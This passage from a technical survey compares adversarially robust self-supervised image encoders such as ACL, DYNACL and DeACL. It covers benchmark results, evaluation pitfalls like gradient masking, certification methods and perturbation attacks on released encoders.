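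The first loss treats all four views of an image as positives for one another, and the second is the cross-entropy loss. The method computes the two attacks separately. Because the number of classes is unknown, it clusters the images five times, into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups, and averages the resulting losses.

The ablations show which of these changes matters most. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 under linear evaluation on CIFAR-10, with twenty-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

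| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One random view attacked, the other clean | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Both random views attacked | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Both random views, attacked and clean | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Original attacked, both random views clean | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, with a low-frequency view | 79.83 | 49.51 |
| The same, with a high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

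Attacking the original image raises robust accuracy by almost seven points over the best arrangement that attacks random views. The high-frequency view adds only a quarter of a point, which could be chance. Removing pseudo-labels lowers clean accuracy from 80.85% to 77.73% and robust accuracy from 50.45% to 48.89%. The number of groups hardly matters. Robust accuracy was 50.12% with 10 groups and 49.03% with 500.

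The figures Qi and Shah list for the finished method differ from those in the original paper by at most 0.6 points.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Clean, Qi and Shah | Robust, Qi and Shah | Clean, Fan | PGD, Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear evaluation | 81.35 | 51.00 | 80.85 | 50.45 |
| Robust linear evaluation | 79.24 | 52.38 | 79.39 | 52.01 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 83.67 | 53.35 | 83.62 | 52.77 |

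In both sets, the frozen encoder with an ordinary linear layer comes within about 2.4 points of the fully fine-tuned network under attack. Fan and colleagues conclude that the frozen features are already robust enough. But under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the frozen encoder scores 42.57% and the fine-tuned network 49.77%. That gap of about seven points means a good part of the final robustness still comes from fine-tuning with labels.

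AdvCL's lead also shrinks when the final task uses a different dataset. Fan and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear layer on STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset. AdvCL beat ACL by eight points on clean images (63.73% against 55.81%) and by four points under PGD, but by less than half a point under AutoAttack (25.74% against 25.29%). AdvCL's pseudo-labels come from ImageNet features, which may explain some of its gain on clean images. An encoder from supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached only 22.26% under AutoAttack, perhaps because training with labels had specialised it for CIFAR-10's classes.

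### The conflict over image alterations

AdvCL's largest gain came from attacking an image that had not been cropped or recoloured. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, explain why this might help. Contrastive learning needs strong alterations, because two different photographs of birds come together in feature space only if some of their altered views resemble each other. Supervised adversarial training learns its classes from labels and normally uses only small shifts and flips. Combining the two kinds of training therefore means choosing between strong and mild alterations.

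Strong alterations can reduce robustness by making the training images unlike the test images. Attacks on small, recoloured crops may barely change an encoder's output, while attacks on whole photographs may change it greatly because training did not limit the encoder's sensitivity on such images. By one statistical measure, Luo and colleagues found that the gap between altered training images and ordinary test images was six times as large with the usual contrastive alterations as with those used in supervised learning.

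They also argue that strong alterations make some images of different classes inseparable. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, a classifier can be right on every permitted version of two images from different classes only if some pixel value differs by more than 16/255. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images meet this condition, but random crops do not, because a black crop from a photograph of a cat can be identical to one from a photograph of a bird. However, this argument relies on the distance between the closest pair of images in the dataset. A few black crops could reduce that distance to zero without doing much harm, so the mismatch between training and test images is probably the more important cause.

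To study the trade-off, Luo and colleagues varied the strength $s$ of the image alterations from 0 to 1. At $s=1$, a crop may cover as little as 10% of the image, and colour distortion occurs with probability 0.8. At $s=0.5$, the smallest crop covers 55% and the probability is 0.4. At $s=0$, only flips remain. Reducing the strength in ACL from 1 to 0.5 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79%, still well below the 46.23% reached by supervised adversarial training. Weaker alterations also lowered clean accuracy, so no fixed strength worked well for both clean accuracy and robustness.

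Their method, DYNACL, starts with strong alterations and weakens them during training. At epoch $t$ of $T$, the strength is

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

With $K=50$ and 1,000 epochs, $s$ falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. As it falls, the emphasis shifts from clean to attacked images, because the clean loss has weight $1-w$ and the adversarial loss $1+w$, where $w=\tfrac{2}{3}(1-s)$. Both weights start at 1 and reach 0.67 and 1.33 halfway through training. By the end, the adversarial loss has between four and five times the weight of the clean loss.

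A second version, DYNACL++, adds about 25 epochs of training on guessed classes. It clusters the features the encoder computes using its normalisation for clean images and trains a linear classifier to predict the cluster numbers. It then trains the whole network adversarially with the TRADES loss. This changes the task from image matching to classification before any true labels are used. Unlike AdvCL, DYNACL++ needs no outside encoder.

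The table gives Luo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, in per cent. All but the last column show accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Pretraining | Linear | Robust linear | Adversarial fine-tuning | Clean, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 | 84.35 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 | 77.90 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 | 79.32 |
| AdvCL, no ImageNet | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 | 73.23 |
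| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 42.57 | 42.54 | 49.97 | 80.85 |
| DYNACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 | 77.41 |
| DYNACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 | 79.81 |

DYNACL++ beats supervised adversarial training by 0.23 points under AutoAttack with a frozen encoder, which Luo and colleagues present as a first for a method without labels. Its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. The supervised baseline used the plain adversarial loss, while DYNACL++ finished with TRADES. Xu and Yang measured 47.30% for supervised TRADES on the same type of network, so DYNACL++ would probably not beat a supervised baseline that also used TRADES.

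On CIFAR-100, supervised training still leads, with 23.27% against 20.05% for DYNACL++. DYNACL++ is most useful when unlabelled images far outnumber labelled ones, as on STL-10, where it reaches 47.21% against 29.21% for supervised training.

The gains from the schedule and from the extra training on guessed classes overlap. Starting from ACL's 37.62%, the schedule alone adds 7.4 points and the extra training alone adds 5.6, but together they add only 8.8. Perhaps both help by making the end of pretraining more like the final task. Shifting the weight towards the adversarial loss matters less, since DYNACL++ still reached 44.81% with equal weights throughout.

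The two rows for AdvCL seem to show that ImageNet adds five points of robustness and more than seven points of clean accuracy. In the original ablation, however, pseudo-labels from a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 gave 80.34% clean accuracy, almost the same as with ImageNet. The choice of attack cannot explain a disagreement in clean accuracy, so some other setting in the retrained version may differ.

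DYNACL also avoids a familiar problem with supervised adversarial training, where robust accuracy on test images starts to fall if training continues for too long. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the supervised network eventually lost 12 points, while DYNACL was still improving after 2,000 epochs.

### Learning the features first and the robustness second

DYNACL moves gradually from one kind of training to the other, while *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates them completely. Its method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder with strong alterations and no attacks, then freezes that encoder as a teacher. A student encoder then trains with only weak alterations, learning to reproduce the teacher's features while resisting attacks.

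For an image $x$, let $z$ be the teacher's feature vector, $f$ the student and $d$ the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Five PGD steps find an attacked image $x^{adv}$ whose student features lie far from $z$. The student then minimises

$$L=d(f(x),z)+2\,d(f(x^{adv}),f(x))$$

If the student's clean features have similarity 0.95 to the target and its attacked features have similarity 0.8 to its clean ones, the loss is 0.05 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.45. The attack accounts for 0.4 of this, so training concentrates on reducing how far the attack shifts the features.

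This loss fits the margin condition more closely than InfoNCE does. The first term keeps the student's features close to the teacher's, which already separate the classes well enough for good clean accuracy, and the second directly penalises the feature shift. The student has no projector, so the loss acts on the same vector that the final classifier takes as input. The loss also needs no negatives, because the teacher's targets differ between images, which prevents collapse.

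Under linear evaluation, DeACL reached 80.17% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 53.95% under PGD and 45.31% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is 2.7 points above AdvCL's and almost the same as DYNACL's. After adversarial fine-tuning, DeACL reached 50.39%, again within 0.2 points of DYNACL.

Changing the second stage back to the contrastive learning settings was very harmful. The table shows the frozen student's accuracy in per cent.

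| Second stage of DeACL | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| Strong alterations of attacked images only | 79.93 | 18.36 | 7.62 |
| Strong alterations of clean images only | 74.85 | 45.45 | 34.47 |
| Strong alterations of both | 48.12 | 17.43 | 6.93 |
| With a projector | 78.80 | 50.60 | 42.48 |
| With negatives | 72.19 | 39.32 | 34.18 |
| Weight decay of 0.000001 instead of 0.0005 | 81.88 | 40.45 | 34.77 |

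Strongly altering the attacked images removed most of the robustness but almost none of the clean accuracy. This supports the view that robustness learned on distorted crops carries over poorly to whole images. But the 38-point loss is far larger than any Luo and colleagues saw with ACL, so the size of the effect depends on the method.

The last row shows the effect of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. RoCL and ACL both used the low value in the table, which lowers DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack by over ten points. Some of the differences between published methods may therefore reflect this setting rather than the method of attack or the choice of positives and negatives.

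When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SimCLR teacher with MoCo v2, accuracy under PGD barely changed (53.97% against 53.95%), and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by one point. They infer that AMOC's lead over ACL probably came from other settings. This is only indirect evidence, because their experiment uses MoCo's queue in a stage without attacks. Teachers trained without negatives gave slightly less robust students, with accuracy between 41.31% and 44.14% under AutoAttack, although most of these students were slightly more accurate on clean images.

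Separating the stages also saves computation. Zhang and colleagues reason that self-supervised learning needs perhaps ten times as many epochs as supervised learning, and that attacks make each epoch take about seven times as long. Combining self-supervised and adversarial training multiplies these factors, to 70 times the computation of ordinary supervised training, whereas doing one after the other adds them, to 17 times. In their measurements, DeACL took 0.45 GPU-days, compared with 2.65 for ACL, 3.18 for RoCL and 12.60 for AdvCL. Luo and colleagues measured shorter times for ACL and AdvCL on their own hardware, 32.7 and 105.0 hours on one GPU. DYNACL took 29.4 hours and DYNACL++ took 30.3, so they save a little time compared with ACL, while DeACL saves most of it.

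### Making attacks on different views agree

*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty to existing methods such as ACL and DYNACL. It starts from a simple causal model in which an image's class depends on its content but not its style. Cropping and recolouring change only the style, so the relation between an image and its attacked version should be the same whichever of these alterations was applied before the attack.

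The penalty, called AIR, compares two alterations $i$ and $j$. For alteration $u$, let $x^u$ be the altered image and $\tilde x^u$ its attacked version. With similarities measured between feature vectors, and sums over the images $x_k$ in a batch, each image receives the number

$$P_u(x)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\tilde x^u)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_k,\tilde x_k^u)/\tau}}\cdot\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\tilde x^u,x^u)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(\tilde x_k^u,x_k^u)/\tau}}$$

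The first fraction is large if the attacked view is unusually close to the unaltered original, and the second is large if the attacked view is unusually close to the clean view. AIR then sums $P_i\log(P_i/P_j)$ over the batch, and this sum is zero if both alterations produce the same numbers. Training adds the sum to the usual loss, along with an attack-free version that compares only clean views.

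Xu and colleagues describe the sum as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but technically it isn't one because the products $P_u$ don't add up to one over the batch. In a batch of two images, fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other give products of 0.09 each. If the second alteration gives products of 0.25 each, the sum is −0.18, which is below the value of zero that perfect agreement gives. This may never matter in large batches where all images have similar fractions, but the formula does not strictly enforce the agreement that the causal argument requires.

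AIR slightly improved DYNACL. On STL-10, clean accuracy rose from 69.59% to 72.30% and robust accuracy from 46.49% to 47.66%. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other damage, accuracy rose from 65.60% to 66.75%. The reported variation is at most 0.2 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The penalty needs an extra pass through the network to get features of the unaltered images, which ACL does not compute, but this adds little computation compared with several attack steps.

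The causal model will not suit every task. It treats colour as style, but a classifier that separates ripe from unripe fruit depends on colour. For that task, an encoder that ignores style more thoroughly would carry less of the information needed.

### Training on fewer images

The same group tackled training time in Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*. Their method, RCS, runs adversarial pretraining on a small part of the dataset, called a coreset, and chooses that part without labels. It measures an encoder's weakness by the largest feature shift that a permitted attack can cause,

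$$RD(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

which is the shift $r$ from the margin condition, except that RCS measures it after the projector and allows other distances.

The ideal coreset is the one that leaves the smallest total shift on a separate set of unlabelled images after training. Testing every possible subset would take far too long, so RCS works in steps:

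1. It computes, for every batch, the direction in which training on that batch would move the encoder's weights.
2. It computes the direction that would most reduce the feature shift on the separate images.
3. It selects the batch whose direction agrees best with that one, updates the weights accordingly, and repeats until the coreset is full.

This step-by-step choice provably falls short of the best coreset by at most a certain amount. That amount grows with the number of selected images, so the guarantee is weak for thousands of images, and the evidence for RCS is mainly experimental. In the experiments, RCS made both ACL and DYNACL about four times as fast, with only a small loss of robustness when encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 were transferred to CIFAR-100 and STL-10. It always did better than a random subset. Because the first step requires attacks on the whole dataset, RCS can save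 time only if training uses each coreset for several epochs.

Xu and colleagues also used RCS to run adversarial contrastive learning on ImageNet, and believe they were the first to do so efficiently. This matters because AdvCL, DYNACL and DeACL drew their main conclusions from experiments with a ResNet-18 on small images. RCS selects images that reduce the feature shift without using the distances between classes, so a dataset with many similar classes is a harder test of whether the resulting robustness carries over.

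### What pretraining adds after full fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning directly addresses the mismatch between images and classes because it uses labels. In Luo and colleagues' table, it narrows the gap between the best and worst self-supervised methods from 20 points to 5.5, and the methods other than RoCL are then within two points of each other.

The modest advantage over supervised training is partly due to the extra training. Under AutoAttack, DYNACL reaches 50.54% accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, 4.3 points more than supervised adversarial training alone (46.23%). But when the supervised network goes through the same fine-tuning as a second round, it reaches 48.96%. Pretraining without labels therefore adds about 1.6 points under attack, and a similar amount on clean images.

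Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared training objectives more systematically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained networks adversarially with contrastive, supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised losses, then tested each objective under linear evaluation, robust linear evaluation and adversarial fine-tuning.

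Full fine-tuning greatly improved the contrastive networks but hardly changed the other two kinds. One would expect this if the contrastive encoder lacks class information, since the other networks had already trained with labels. After fine-tuning, the contrastive networks had the highest accuracy of the three, both on clean images and under PGD. Contrastive pretraining thus seems to provide something useful that labels alone do not, in line with the small advantage of DYNACL.

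Ghofrani and colleagues used CKA, a standard similarity index, to compare features in different layers. In networks without adversarial training, clean and attacked images produced clearly different features. In adversarially trained networks, the two sets of features were much alike under all three objectives, and networks in which they were more alike near the end were also more robust. This fits the margin condition, because the classifier uses only the final features.

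They go further and suggest that adversarial training drives all networks towards a universal set of features, whatever the training objective. Similarity between clean and attacked features within each network is not enough to show this, because two networks could each have features that attacks barely change and still represent images quite differently. If all networks learned the same features, it would also be hard to explain why fine-tuning helps one kind of network so much more than the others.

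The benefit of pretraining is easier to see when labels are scarce. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, using the same guessed-label procedure as ACL. It reached 76.77% accuracy on clean images and 46.95% under AutoAttack. This is slightly more robust than their network from supervised adversarial training with all the labels, though almost eight points less accurate on clean images.

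## How robustness is measured and what can be proved

Robust accuracy can change a great deal with the attack and the test set-up. With the frozen RoCL encoder, Kim, Tack and Hwang measured 77.35% on CIFAR-10 under the CW attack, an older gradient-based method, and 40.27% under twenty-step PGD. The RoCL encoders that later groups tested scored between 26% and 41% under AutoAttack.

The earlier results for RoCL and ACL showed that the budget, the evaluation protocol and the choice of normalisation parameters can matter just as much. A robust accuracy figure means little unless all three are reported with it, along with the norm and the number of attack steps.

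### AutoAttack and hidden gradients

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that results would depend less on how well each tester tunes the attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a network gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four:

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
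2. APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss and aims at several wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, instead of the largest loss within the budget.
4. Square uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake.

APGD-T uses a different loss because the gradient of cross-entropy almost disappears when a network is very confident. Suppose the three highest class scores are 10, 6 and 2. Multiplying every score by 25 doesn't change any prediction, but it reduces the runner-up's probability from about 2% to about $10^{-44}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to handle reliably. PGD then has almost no gradient to follow. In its simplest form, the alternative loss divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest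 scores. Here that ratio is 4/8, and multiplying the scores doesn't change it.

A defence that makes gradients useless in this way can look strong when it isn't. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences had this flaw. Some saturated the gradients, some included a step with no useful gradient, and others added randomness. Warning signs include a one-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step one, an attack computed on a different network that does more damage than one computed on the defended network, and accuracy that stays high even when the budget is large enough to ruin the image.

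### Attacks that average over randomness

Randomness misleads PGD because each gradient is correct for only one random draw. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws. If $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are random alterations and $F$ is the classifier, the attack follows

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(F(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.1, and each draw adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 64 draws divides the standard deviation by eight and raises this to 79%.

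Kim, Tack and Hwang tried a version of RoCL that averages its features over 30 random crops and recolourings of each test image. Averaging raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy on adversarial images made using another network by 0.1 points. Under an attack that also averaged over the transformations, this version scored 33.24%, seven points below plain RoCL under PGD. Plain RoCL uses no randomness at test time, so the averaged attack on it is the same as PGD. The random transformations therefore gave no protection against an attacker who knew about them, and probably made the classifier easier to fool.

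Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *RUSH*, report a much higher figure, 79.5% under AutoAttack, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Qi and Shah list RUSH among the adversarial methods, but it does not train on adversarial examples. It trains a SimCLR encoder with uniform noise of up to ±0.3 added to every pixel value of one view. The linear layer also trains on noisy images. At test time, RUSH classifies 64 noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote.

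To account for this randomness, Pang and colleagues modified the standard version of AutoAttack to average over 64 noisy copies. They made the same change to twenty-step PGD, which left accuracy at 77.8%, compared with 86.2% when PGD did not account for the noise.

Even so, their own results show that 79.5% is too high. When they used PGD to make attacked images on an ACL network and gave these to RUSH, it classified only 62.3% correctly. A working attack on RUSH itself should do at least as much damage as images made to fool a different network. Pang and colleagues write that every method did worst against the attack designed for it, but RUSH did worse against the images made on the ACL network.

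Other results suggest the same conclusion. AutoAttack contains an improved form of PGD and three other attacks, yet RUSH scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in five of seven comparisons. One possible reason is that AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it, and the network may classify that image correctly again with fresh noise. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 80 increased accuracy slightly, from 77.5% to 78.3%. Increasing the noise to ±0.7 raised accuracy under PGD to 85.0%, almost equal to the clean accuracy of 85.5%. Pang and colleagues consider this a strength, but heavier noise also makes gradients harder to estimate.

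The 62.3% is an upper limit on RUSH's accuracy under attack, since an attack designed for RUSH could lower it further. A better test would use many more noisy copies of the input to estimate each gradient, and would combine attacks computed on RUSH with attacks transferred from other networks.

### The methods side by side

The table compares supervised networks with pretraining methods that attack pixels. It gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255. It omits RUSH because of the problems with its figure. For the self-supervised methods, clean accuracy is measured with a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. That classifier was trained on attacked images for AMOC and on clean images for the others.

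| Method | Year | Clean | AutoAttack, frozen encoder | AutoAttack, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 2020 | 77.90 | 26.12 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 2020 | 79.32 | 37.62 | 49.46 |
| AMOC | 2020 | 84.22 | 40.89 | 48.06 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 2021 | 80.85 | 42.57 | 49.97 |
| SimSiam with TARO | 2022 | 74.87 | 36.39 | – |
| DeACL | 2022 | 80.17 | 45.31 | 50.39 |
| DYNACL | 2023 | 77.41 | 45.04 | 50.54 |
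| DYNACL++ | 2023 | 79.81 | 46.46 | 50.31 |
| Supervised TRADES | 2019 | 80.68 | – | 47.30 |
| Supervised, extra images, ResNet-18 | 2021 | 83.5 | – | 57.0 |
| Supervised, extra images, WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 92.2 | – | 66.5 |

Every network in the table except the last is a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights. The last, a WideResNet-70-16, has about 267 million. The last two networks are by Rebuffi and colleagues. Pang and colleagues tested the smaller one themselves and cited the larger one in 2022 as the leader on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Supervised results have since improved, with Bartoldson and colleagues reporting about 74% in 2024 for an even larger network.

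As in the previous section, adversarial fine-tuning removes most of the differences between pretraining methods. The figures come from several papers with different settings, so gaps of about a point mean little. Extra training images raised a supervised ResNet-18 to 57.0%, 6.5 points above the best pretrained ResNet-18. None of the pretraining methods in the table used these extra images or a network of the largest size, so it is unclear how much of the gap to 66.5% they could close.

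### Tasks other than classification

The table covers only one task, but one encoder often serves several. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, also tested segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is. They took a vision transformer trained with DINO, made it more robust with DeACL, and trained a linear layer for each task.

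The evaluation used two kinds of attack, both with 20 PGD steps and perturbations limited to 8/255. The feature attack moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value without using the task. The task attack raises the loss of the finished system. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after DeACL. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. For depth, lower scores are better.

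| Task and dataset | Clean | Feature attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Classification, STL-10 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.23 |
| Segmentation, CityScapes | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

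DeACL greatly improved robustness to the feature attack but barely improved robustness to the task attack. This fits the margin condition from the previous section, since the feature attack moves the features far but in any direction, while the task attack uses the linear layer to find a direction that causes misclassification. Testing with the feature attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 73% on CIFAR-10 for a classifier that PGD reduces to 2%.

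These results are much worse than the 53.95% under PGD that Zhang and colleagues measured for DeACL on CIFAR-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the change of dataset, since they trained on ImageNet while Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10. The partial success on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, supports this. But Kowalczuk and colleagues also trained with a budget of only 4/255, half the test budget, and without weight decay, which mattered a lot in the original DeACL experiments. They also describe the training attacks as targeting the original encoder rather than the one being trained, which would make training easier. The benchmark therefore shows that robustness can fail to carry over between tasks, but it doesn't show that a better-trained encoder would fail too.

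The benchmark does not test contrastive encoders directly, because DINO uses no negatives. In preliminary experiments, features from SimCLR and SimSiam were not good enough for segmentation or depth estimation. DINOv2, a successor to DINO with better features, was not more robust. Its depth errors were smaller than DINO's on clean images (0.46 and 0.49 for two model sizes) but larger under the task attack (2.74 and 2.60).

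### Verifying an encoder without labels

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so verification tries to prove that no permitted change can cause a given error. *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning* (Wang and Liu, 2022) defines such an error without labels or a downstream task. Given an image $x^+$ and a negative image $x^-$, the encoder $f$ passes at budget ε if every version $x'$ of $x^+$ within that budget has features more similar to those of $x^+$ than to those of $x^-$. The robust radius of the pair is the largest budget at which this holds.

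Both cosine similarities divide by the length of $f(x')$, so the condition becomes

$$(e^+-e^-)\cdot f(x')>0$$

where $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the features of the two original images, scaled to length one. If $e^+$ is (1, 0) and $e^-$ is (0.6, 0.8), their difference is (0.4, −0.8). An attacked image with features (0.9, 0.43) gives 0.016 and just passes, while one with features (0.8, 0.6) gives −0.16 and fails. The difference acts as a linear layer with fixed weights, so tools for verifying classifiers also work here.

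Computing the exact minimum over all permitted images is intractable for large networks. Wang and Liu therefore use CROWN and a stronger relative of it, which bound the network's nonlinear units above and below with linear functions to get a lower bound on the true minimum. A positive lower bound proves that the encoder passes, but the encoder may still pass when the bound is negative. In one setting, PGD failed to fool the encoder on any of 100 image pairs, but the stronger verifier could prove that the encoder passes for only 55% of them, and CROWN for 34%.

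For a small convolutional network trained with RoCL on CIFAR-10, about 90% of 500 images had average certified radii between 0.044 and 0.093, or roughly 11/255 to 24/255. Each average covers 20 negatives, with one radius per negative. An attacker who wants the encoder to mistake an image for any other can choose the nearest of thousands, so the smallest radius matters more than these seemingly large averages.

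Wang and Liu also present a theorem that the encoder's radius is an upper bound on the radius of the downstream classifier. Users would need a lower bound to guarantee the classifier's robustness, whereas this one would only let them rule out a large classifier radius when the encoder's radius is small. The proof models the distances to the negatives with extreme value theory, which describes the limiting behaviour of the smallest or largest values in a big sample, and relates the classifier's confidence to these distances. The bound can fail if the negative shows the same class as the original. For example, an attack with a small budget may make the encoder confuse two cats, while the classifier still correctly labels the image "cat" at a much larger budget.

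The experiments still support the radius as a rough measure. Wang and Liu trained encoders against increasingly strong attacks and trained the linear layer only on clean images. The encoder radii, the classifier radii and the classifier's accuracy under PGD all increased together. The journal version, *RVCL* (Wang and Liu, 2023), adds a probabilistic definition of verification.

### Guarantees from random noise

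Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for the encoder and classifier together, and it needs no access to the network's inner workings. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent prediction. Suppose a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability at least $p$, where $p$ exceeds one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

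$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. This exceeds the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR images, but guarantees robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes of only about 2.7/255. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74. To cover all of these with the same noise, the classifier would have to assign a different class to fewer than one in several hundred billion noisy copies. With σ = 1, $p$ = 0.96 would be enough, but noise that strong hides most of an image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

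The tester must also estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If 64 copies all get the same class, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.90, which gives a radius of 1.27σ. Larger radii need thousands of copies, and each copy requires a full pass through the encoder.

RUSH uses the same voting but reports no certified radii, and its noise could not provide one at the perturbation size used in its tests. If an attack shifts one pixel value by 8/255, the noise ranges of ±0.3 around the original and shifted values still overlap by about 94.8%. If all 3,072 values shift by this amount, the overlap falls to 0.948 to the power of 3,072, or about $10^{-72}$. The two images then have almost no noisy copies in common, so a classifier could give different answers for the two sets.

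One result from RUSH is still useful for smoothing, because a guarantee requires an encoder that works well on noisy images. With noise in both training stages and voting at test time, the contrastive network reached 87.8% on clean images, compared with 63.6% for a supervised one. The supervised network had reached 87.6% without noise, which is low for a ResNet-18, so a better-trained one might narrow the gap. Pang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a natural robustness of contrastive encoders, since matching two views should make features change slowly as the image changes. But their plain SimCLR network scored 0.0% under PGD, so any such effect does not protect against perturbations chosen by an attacker.

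### Bounds on the average downstream loss

Researchers can also study theoretically whether an encoder that resists attacks in pretraining will resist them in downstream tasks. In *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Zou and Liu (2023) show that the contrastive loss under attack in pretraining gives an upper bound on the average loss under attack in downstream tasks. They focus on linear models and multi-layer networks under $\ell_p$ attacks with $p\ge 1$.

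They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A family that fits them easily can also do well on its training data by chance, so its training loss reveals less about new data. Bounds of this kind usually have the form

$$\text{downstream loss}\;\le\;\text{a multiple of the pretraining loss}+\text{a complexity term}$$

where the complexity term shrinks as the number of training images grows.

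The bound supports the idea behind RoCL and ACL, since reducing the adversarial loss in pretraining also lowers the bound for later tasks. It doesn't give a safe radius for any particular image, and the average loss over tasks can be low even when the loss on one task is high. For deep networks, the complexity terms are often so large that the bound exceeds the loss from guessing.

Theories of contrastive learning also tend to assume, as Wang and Liu do, that a positive is another image from the same hidden class. In practice it is another view of the same image, which gives the encoder much less information about classes. The bound also requires the true maximum of the attacked loss. PGD may miss that maximum, so a bound computed from a PGD loss would not be a valid guarantee.

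## Attacking and protecting an encoder after its release

AutoAttack assumes that the attacker knows the whole classifier, but an attacker who knows only the encoder can also do a lot of damage. Research groups and companies publish encoders such as SimCLR and MoCo, and many users download one and add a classifier or fine-tune the network. An attacker can download the same encoder and prepare changes to images without knowing who will use the encoder or for what task. The attacker changes only the images, unlike in a backdoor attack, which tampers with the encoder.

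### Attacks without a task

An attacker who does not know the task has no labels to work with, but can still push an image's features away from where they were. With $f$ for the encoder and $d$ for a distance between feature vectors, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

or, to make the image pass for a chosen image $x_t$, minimises $d(f(x+\delta),f(x_t))$. Both are input-level attacks. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's attack on MoCo v2 was of the second kind.

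That attack computes a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is a single change that works on most images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

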